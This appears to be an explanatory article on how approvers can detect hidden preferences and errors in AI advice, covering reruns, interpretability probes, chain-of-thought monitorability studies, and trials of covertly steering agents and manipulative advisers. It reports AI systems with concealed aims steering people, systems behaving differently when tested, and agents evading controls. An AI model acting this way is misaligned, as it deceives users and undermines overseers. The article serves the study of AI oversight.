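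The manager can also change something that should not matter, such as the commission. But removing the commission from the original case would probably prove nothing, because B has the lower expected cost with or without it. A factor that favors the same option as the stated reasons can influence the AI without changing its recommendation. The manager needs a case in which the commission and the stated reasons favor different options, such as the one with a failure cost of $3 million, where A has the slightly lower expected cost.

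One run with the commission and one without may still mislead, because many systems give different answers to the same question. Suppose the manager runs this version 20 times with the commission and 20 times without:

| Commission from Supplier B | Recommends A | Recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 14 |
| None | 15 | 5 |

If the commission made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 100 such tests. The manager would have good evidence that the commission affects the advice, even if all 40 explanations discussed only price and reliability. The AI also recommended B five times when there was no commission, which suggests that something else is wrong too, perhaps an error in the arithmetic.

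Researchers have the same trouble with chance variation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides test data and code, including a way to filter cases so that those dominated by random noise distort the results less.

Reruns have other limits. They can expose only influences that someone thinks to test and can change, and a manager usually can't edit the operator's instructions. Some changes also alter more than one thing. Replacing a supplier's name with "Supplier X", for example, removes any bias attached to the name, but it also keeps the model from using background information about the company. With an agent, the tester has to repeat the task on a copy of the files, with email and payments disabled, or the test might send the invoices. A system with a concealed aim could also behave differently if it detected the test.

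### Repeated runs, separate records and interpretability

Running a system several times on identical input shows how stable its advice is. If the assistant recommends B in 11 runs out of 20, the manager should treat the choice as close, however confident each explanation sounds. The explanations are worth comparing too. An assistant that always recommends B, but cites reliability in one run and delivery speed in the next, may be justifying a choice that depends on something else, or it may have several good reasons. Repetition cannot reveal a stable bias, because an assistant that always favours the supplier who pays commission will look consistent.

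Records kept by separate software can contradict an explanation. If the assistant cites the delivery terms but the log shows that it never opened the contract, the manager knows that it didn't get the claim from reading the contract. A log can also show that the assistant read an instruction file it left out of its explanation, but not what effect the file had. An assistant may open a document and not use it, and a preference from training would leave no entry in the log.

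Researchers can use interpretability tools to look for evidence inside the model. One of the simpler ones is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a piece of information from the model's internal activity. To build one that detects the commission, researchers would record that activity in many cases with a commission and many without, then train the probe to tell them apart. Young cites research suggesting that models' internal activity can contain information, missing from their written reasoning, about whether an answer is correct.

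If the probe detects the commission, the information is present in the model, but it may not have influenced the recommendation. To test whether it did, researchers would have to alter that part of the model's internal activity and see whether the advice changes, much as a rerun alters an input. Approvers rarely have the access this requires, so the developer or an outside auditor would have to do it. Probes also detect only what researchers build them to look for.

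Some recommendations allow a more direct solution. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. This guarantees that the reasons are faithful, because the answer comes from the code. The purchasing assistant could put its figures in a spreadsheet formula and recommend whichever supplier was cheaper. The manager would know exactly how the figures led to the recommendation, but not why the assistant chose those figures or left out a third supplier. The method is also little use for open-ended questions that nobody can reduce to a formula.

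### The case for showing written reasoning anyway

Despite these problems, written reasoning often reveals things that nothing else does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most of the models tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

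The paper's score is the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good cases.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A model can do only so much work internally, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate steps and use them later. Leaving out a step it needs could make the answer wrong. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI also found that models had less control over their written reasoning when they reasoned for longer.

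This protects approvers better against elaborate schemes than against simple preferences. An agent planning to get around a security control may have to work out several steps in writing. An assistant that favours Supplier B needs no plan, because it can recommend B by giving B's strengths slightly more weight, and even a long text might not show this. The manager learns something important if the reasoning mentions the commission, but can't rule out the commission's influence if it doesn't.

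Few approvers will read all of the reasoning. In Young's tests, the typical reasoning behind one multiple-choice answer ran from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. The monitor in OpenAI's paper was another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, so the results don't show what a busy manager would notice. It is more realistic to have a second model read the reasoning and show the approver any passage that conflicts with the final explanation, with a link to the full text. The approver would then depend on the second model to pick the right passages.

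## Do approvers notice a hidden preference, and does disclosing it help?

The purchasing assistant's stated reasons may not reveal that it prefers Supplier B, but the manager might still notice from how the assistant argues or what it leaves out. Researchers can test this by giving an AI a preference, hiding it from the people who work with the AI, and looking at what those people choose.

### A lean set by coin flip

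*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of this kind. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The trial tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment.

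Each participant acted as chief analyst for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The board required the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and delivered an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

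Participants had to make four analytical decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers put this preference in a hidden instruction. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, the instruction also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

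The table's descriptions of the options come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and its agreement rates from a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Options | Participants who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
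| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

Each of these options is defensible. For example, counting each farm equally shows what the service does for a typical farm, while weighting by production shows what it does for the cooperative's total output. A board could reasonably want to know either.

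Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The trial's main measure was the share of participants who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the share who chose the same option when the agent favoured the alternative. The estimate was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which matches 86 − 14 because the agent favoured each option equally often.

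Participants also gave up positions they had already taken. In 38 cases, a participant stated a preference before the agent did. Participants switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent argued for something different on two of the decisions, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

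### The effect on the final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. The direct effect was weaker here. 54% of participants recommended extending the service when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069), which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agent's preference also seemed to make participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this result could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.110).

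The final recommendation was not mostly the participants' own, because it rested on an estimate that depended on the four earlier decisions. Once participants had the estimate, they only had to compare it with the board's threshold, which left little to argue about. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the leans on those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

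A board member who received one of these reports could confirm that the estimate was above 4% and that the recommendation followed from it. Neither check would reveal that the agent's preference had already influenced the estimate.

### Why honest reasons did not reveal the lean

The agent could argue for either option without misleading anyone. If the coin flip made it favour counting each farm equally, it could say that a few large farms would otherwise dominate the result, and if the coin landed the other way, it could say that the cooperative depends on total output. Both arguments were true. The participant heard one of them, and checking it would have shown that it was sound, but not whether the agent had weighed both options or was following an instruction.

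The missing information was the case for the other option. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and participants often didn't ask. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, so many participants probably had no opinion yet to overturn. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to the first figure or proposal presented.

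More disclosure of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have correctly cited its sources, stated its confidence and listed its assumptions while still arguing for only one side. A check for errors would have found nothing. In the full disclosure for the factory's purchase, only the alternatives and the operating instructions directly address this problem.

Nobody in the trial suspected that the agent had been assigned a position. Participants who followed it on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who resisted at least once, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100.

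Afterwards, the researchers asked participants why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly give it as their reason without naming who made it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Either way, anyone who read these explanations to find out how much the AI had contributed would have got the wrong answer. An organisation that asks approvers for written reasons may likewise receive the AI's reasons presented as the approver's own.

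### How far do the results apply?

The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years or less of data analysis experience. Specialists who work on the same problem every week may have firmer opinions about which measure to use.

The researchers had also told the agent to favour one side, which probably made it argue harder than usual. But ordinary agents have preferences too. When it wasn't told which side to take, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial does not show how strongly people follow an agent that has a preference but hasn't been told to argue for it.

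The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration hardly matters for the 86% figure, because the choice of analysis couldn't explain a result so far from 50%, but it is a reason to be more cautious about borderline results such as the 17-point effect on the final recommendation.

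The results are also a strong argument for using the agent. Of the 61 participants, 50 used the agent and 11 chose to work without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious flaws in the method or code of three of the 50, compared with six of the 11. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it.

A gap of 55% to 6% would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small, but the 11 chose not to use the AI agent and may differ from the others in training, coding skill or how seriously they take a paid exercise. The true rate for people like them is also very uncertain, since six out of 11 is compatible with anything from about 23% to 83%. Anthropic makes the agent, so it has an interest in this comparison.

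The benefit is still plausible, and it involves a different kind of hidden consideration. An agent can remove errors from an analysis while introducing a bias. An organisation that counted only errors would see a clear improvement and might then review the agent's work less closely.

### Advisers that aim to mislead

The agent in Anthropic's trial was honest and argued for defensible options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers whose hidden aim was to steer people towards a bad option. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published a later version in September 2026.

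The 233 participants considered either financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each choice had one best option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist, buying one that required a subscription, or coping through self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser.

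Of the three advisers, the neutral one tried to help the user. The researchers gave the second a hidden aim, expressed as a score. It earned 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version. The third had the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

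| Choices | Adviser | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned possible ulterior motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
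| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The figures come from the results section of the 2025 paper. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral financial adviser, but the reported effect size fits 28.3%. In the published version, the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a harmful option by a factor of roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for financial choices and 20 for emotional ones.

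The tactics made little difference to how many people switched, so a developer or operator with bad intentions would need only a goal that conflicts with the user's, and no knowledge of psychology. The tactics may have made the adviser's ulterior motives easier to detect. In the financial scenarios, participants were about twice as likely to mention such motives with the tactics as without them, though with around 40 people in each group, the difference is only a handful.

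Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, so more of them may have been suspicious than said so. But suspicion seems to have given them little protection, since the adviser that aroused more of it was barely less effective. Perhaps participants became suspicious too late, or didn't know which option to distrust.

The choices were hypothetical, and users had at least ten rounds of conversation with an adviser that had their personality profile, which is more exposure than most approvers get. The high helpfulness ratings are still relevant to any workplace, because a staff survey can show that people like an assistant without showing whose interests it serves.

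### Does expertise protect?

凤凰网 reports that in Anthropic's trial, none of the factors examined (research experience, self-rated expertise, education and attitudes to AI) reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest protective effect, but they would probably have noticed if experts were largely immune.

Even before AI agents existed, professionals were poor at recognising such influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

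Expertise does seem to help when there are errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Participants who delegated more to the agent got further, but their solutions were invalid more often. The experts tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

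The two findings are consistent because an expert who examines the output can recognise an invalid solution when it fails some test, but if the agent prefers one valid method over another, the output passes every test the expert knows. Expertise could help an analyst think of the other method and defend it, but only if the analyst considers whether there was a choice.

Expertise only partly protects approvers, even against errors. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but still lost much of their accuracy. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

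### Agreement among copies of one model

An approver who doubts a single analysis can commission several and see whether they agree. This works among people because different analysts tend to make different choices. If the analysts all use the same AI model, their agreement may come from the model.

Suppose ten analysts each choose between two equally defensible methods. If each chooses by coin flip, at least nine will agree only about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that all ten use an agent that always prefers the first method, and that each follows it with 86% probability, as in Anthropic's trial. At least nine will choose the first method about 58% of the time. A reader who saw nine out of ten analysts agree would naturally conclude that the first method was better, although neither is.

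凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn this "false consensus" could make AI safety reviews less independent. If a safety team uses a model to analyse that model's own risks, then asks a second team to check the work with the same model, it may learn very little from the second team's agreement.

Runs of the same model do not always resemble one another, however. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Codex's methods were as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. The task may explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's trial, because these agents could try dozens of statistical models in a single run,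 while the agent for the farming cooperative had to choose one option for each decision.

In the same study, when Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis, such as how many of them had to be statistically significant.

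An approver who read 20 of those conclusions would see overwhelming agreement, but would have reached a different conclusion by fixing the rule in advance and applying it to the estimates. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook, by contrast, changed their choice of methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions, so not every hidden instruction affects the result.

### What disclosure does to human advisers

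Neither Anthropic's trial nor the experiment by Sabour and colleagues included a group that was told of the AI's preference before deciding. The two studies show that people rarely notice a hidden preference, but not whether telling them about it would help. Most of what researchers know about the effect of disclosure comes from studies of human advisers with conflicts of interest.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers who were paid for high estimates gave higher figures when they had to disclose this than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

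An invented example shows how disclosure can make a listener's estimate less accurate. A jar contains $18. An adviser with a secret interest says it contains $21, and the listener believes this and is wrong by $3. When the interest is disclosed, the adviser says $25. The listener subtracts $2 to allow for the bias and is wrong by $5.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their figures to offset an expected discount, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. Training could produce a similar effect in an AI assistant without any such feeling. If a developer trains the assistant to get its recommendations accepted, and disclosure makes users more sceptical, the training could favour more forceful arguments. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by comparing the assistant's advice with and without the disclosure.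 Even if the conjecture is wrong, knowing that an adviser has an interest isn't enough to work out how much to discount the advice.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people may feel obliged to follow advice they distrust once they know the adviser would benefit. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A manager probably feels less obligation towards software than towards a salesperson, but might feel some towards a colleague who chose the software or a supplier they know. An approval system can easily provide these conditions. For example, the organisation's own software could display the commission, and the manager could have a day to reverse the decision.

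Disclosure has better results when advisers can avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to reject them when they had the choice, so that they had nothing to disclose. A rule requiring the purchasing assistant's operator to reveal its 2% commission might therefore do the most good before any manager reads the disclosure, by giving the operator a reason to refuse the commission.

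### Telling people that an AI is biased

An experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in Science Advances, comes closer to the case of an AI with a disclosed bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that 2,582 people in two studies wrote about social issues with an AI whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. In the second study, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards.

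Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias or its influence. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift. The researchers had expected both to work, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

This evidence is discouraging, but it doesn't settle what a disclosure would do for an approver. The study measured opinions on social issues, not decisions about a particular recommendation. Participants also wrote the biased arguments themselves, with the AI's help, and writing in favour of a position is a well-known way to come to believe it. In the first study, people who only read a list of the AI's arguments changed their minds less. A manager who reads a finished recommendation is more like them, while an analyst who spends an hour building a report with an agent is more like the participants who wrote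 with the AI.

The warning was also general. Participants heard that the AI would be biased and that they should be careful, but not how to be careful. Merely labelling advice as AI-generated gives even less guidance. In an older study of dishonesty reported in VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*, people followed advice to lie for profit even when they knew it came from an AI.

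### What can an approver do with a disclosed lean?

Someone who fully understands a bias still cannot recover all the information lost to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model in which an AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts.

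The purchasing assistant can illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose each supplier is the better choice half the time, and a neutral assistant identifies the better one in 80% of cases. An assistant that leans towards B recommends B in 95% of the cases where B is better, but also in 60% of the cases where A is better. When it recommends B, the probability that B really is better is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

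When it recommends A, the probability that A is better is

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) = 89%.

Both figures are above 50%, so a manager with nothing else to go on should follow the recommendation in either case, and will be right 67.5% of the time. A manager who didn't know about the lean would make the same choices and be right just as often. Discounting the recommendation, even by the right amount, can't raise accuracy to the 80% achieved with a neutral assistant.

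The disclosure becomes useful if the manager can investigate. A recommendation of B is then worth checking with a second quote or a call to a previous customer, while a recommendation of A is more reliable than it looks, because the assistant made it despite favouring B. To tell which recommendations to check, the manager needs to know which supplier the assistant favours and roughly how strongly. "This assistant may be biased" doesn't include either fact, and "We earn a commission from B" identifies the supplier but not the strength of the preference. The operator could show the strength by publishing how often the assistant recommends B with and without the commission (14 and 5 runs out of 20 in the earlier example).

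## Do sources, explanations and confidence levels help people reject wrong advice?

Wrong advice is easier to study than slanted advice, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can measure how often people approve it and how often they approve correct advice. A useful disclosure makes people approve less wrong advice without making them reject much more correct advice.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

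Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could improve simply by agreeing with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

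The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned a bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the phrases that suggested a review was positive or negative, or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

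On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for those who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% for those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so average accuracy barely changed. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

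Modern chatbots explain their answers in fluent paragraphs, but people still accept wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people on questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. The researchers prepared the explanations with GPT-4o and took the source links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

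| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Three source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative differences mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising on questions where the wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both, and made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions that might have exposed a mistake. After a wrong answer with no explanation or links, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

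Some explanations accidentally helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. In the one about Brazil, the population figures contradicted the "yes" answer: about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Approvers can't count on such contradictions, and better models will probably produce fewer of them.

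### Checking has to be cheaper than doing the task

A reader can catch the mistake about Brazil by comparing two numbers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this kind of saving in effort determines whether an explanation works. Other researchers had treated overreliance as a result of cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat it as a choice, though not always a conscious one:

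1. A person who receives AI advice can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it unchecked.
2. Doing the task and checking the advice both take effort. Accepting takes almost none, but the person loses something if the advice is wrong.
3. The person weighs these costs and benefits and takes the option that seems most worthwhile.
4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking cheap enough to be worth the effort.

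A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* what the approver loses by accepting a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's recommendations are wrong and each mistake costs the manager $400. Checking a recommendation then saves $20 on average. If the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10 and is worth doing, but a half-hour check costs $30, which is more than it saves. So if an explanation takes half an hour to verify, the manager would be better off signing without checking it, even if the explanation is honest.

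Approvers have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the error rate falls to 1%, the average saving falls to $4 and even the ten-minute check stops being worthwhile, so the remaining errors go through. *L* is the approver's own loss, so a manager whose employer pays for mistakes has less reason to check than the employer would like.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The explanation made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following the path was far easier than solving the maze.

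The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. None of the 15 people shown a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

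This may explain why the law school explanations didn't help. Participants still had to work through the question to check an argument for one answer. But the mazes were an unusually favorable test of explanations, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer without any flaw the reader would notice. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) also warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

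Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the cases where explanations help to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a complicated network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection.

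Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI together did better than either alone even without the explanations. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

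If they are right, explanations are of limited use for many of the decisions approvers make. No explanation lets an approver verify that a defendant will be arrested again, because it hasn't happened yet. The factory manager can verify the arithmetic and the prices in the signed quotes, but not that Supplier A has a 4% chance of failing next year. Finding a flaw in an explanation also doesn't always show that the AI's answer is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that route is impossible, but another route might still lead to the same exit.

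Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a decision. A signed quote is just as easy to check whether or not it influenced the assistant. Their view holds for an error in a single recommendation, but checking facts doesn't help the manager with a lean, because every stated fact may be correct.

### When is a confidence figure useful?

In most of these experiments, "confidence" means the estimated chance that the AI's answer is right, which Directive 203 would call a likelihood. An approver can read this number with almost no effort and use it to decide what to check, but it has to be accurate and differ between good and bad recommendations.

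Suppose a manager has time to check only 20 of an assistant's 100 recommendations. The manager picks the 20 with the lowest stated confidence and finds every error in those 20. The table compares three invented assistants, each of which gets 80 of its 100 recommendations right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% on all 100 (80 right) | About 4 |
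| Informative | 90% on 80 (72 right), 40% on 20 (8 right) | 12 |
| Misleading | 90% on 80 (62 right), 40% on 20 (18 right) | 2 |

The uniform assistant is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its record, but the manager can only check at random. The misleading assistant's figures are worse than none, because they lead the manager to check the wrong 20 recommendations. Bad figures can also hurt readers who have no time to check, since they may approve everything marked 90% and refuse sound recommendations marked 40%.

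A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>m</sub> ÷ *N*) × |conf<sub>m</sub> − acc<sub>m</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in a band, *N* is the total, conf<sub>m</sub> is the band's average confidence and acc<sub>m</sub> is the share of its answers that are right. For the misleading assistant, this is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.775| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.90| = 0.20. For the other two it is zero, so the measure does not distinguish the useful assistant from the useless one. A second measure does. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 50% means no better than guessing.

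*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare the confidence of three older models with that of people reading their answers. Each model's confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Across two experiments, 301 participants read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people's estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' own figures. On the second measure, the models scored 75% to 78% and people scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal figures contained useful information about their mistakes, but their usual explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

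People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". An organisation that asks its assistant for longer explanations could therefore get more approvals without its staff getting better at spotting wrong advice.

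Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In cases where these words matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. The researchers found this by reanalysing existing responses and did not test a system that matched its words to its confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, the matched wording didn't lead people to better answers. When participants overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. An approver is often better placed, because refusing a recommendation or asking for more information doesn't require knowing what to do instead.

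The models in that study are old, but calibration is still a problem. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures designed for classifiers, such as expected calibration error (ECE), miss many of the failures of current models. For example, an agent repeatedly decides whether to act, look for more evidence, verify a result or ask for help. It could be well calibrated about facts and still act too readily.

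### Words of doubt

People respond strongly to how an AI words its confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

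Reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a writer might swap just to avoid repetition. Most people relied on "I would answer it's", though it expresses no particular confidence. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The larger differences are a good reason to use numbers or a fixed scale, as the intelligence agencies do for likelihood.

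*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that words of doubt can prevent errors. In the study, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Some of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. People who saw AI answers with no expression of doubt were right 63.9% of the time. When the AI began half its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

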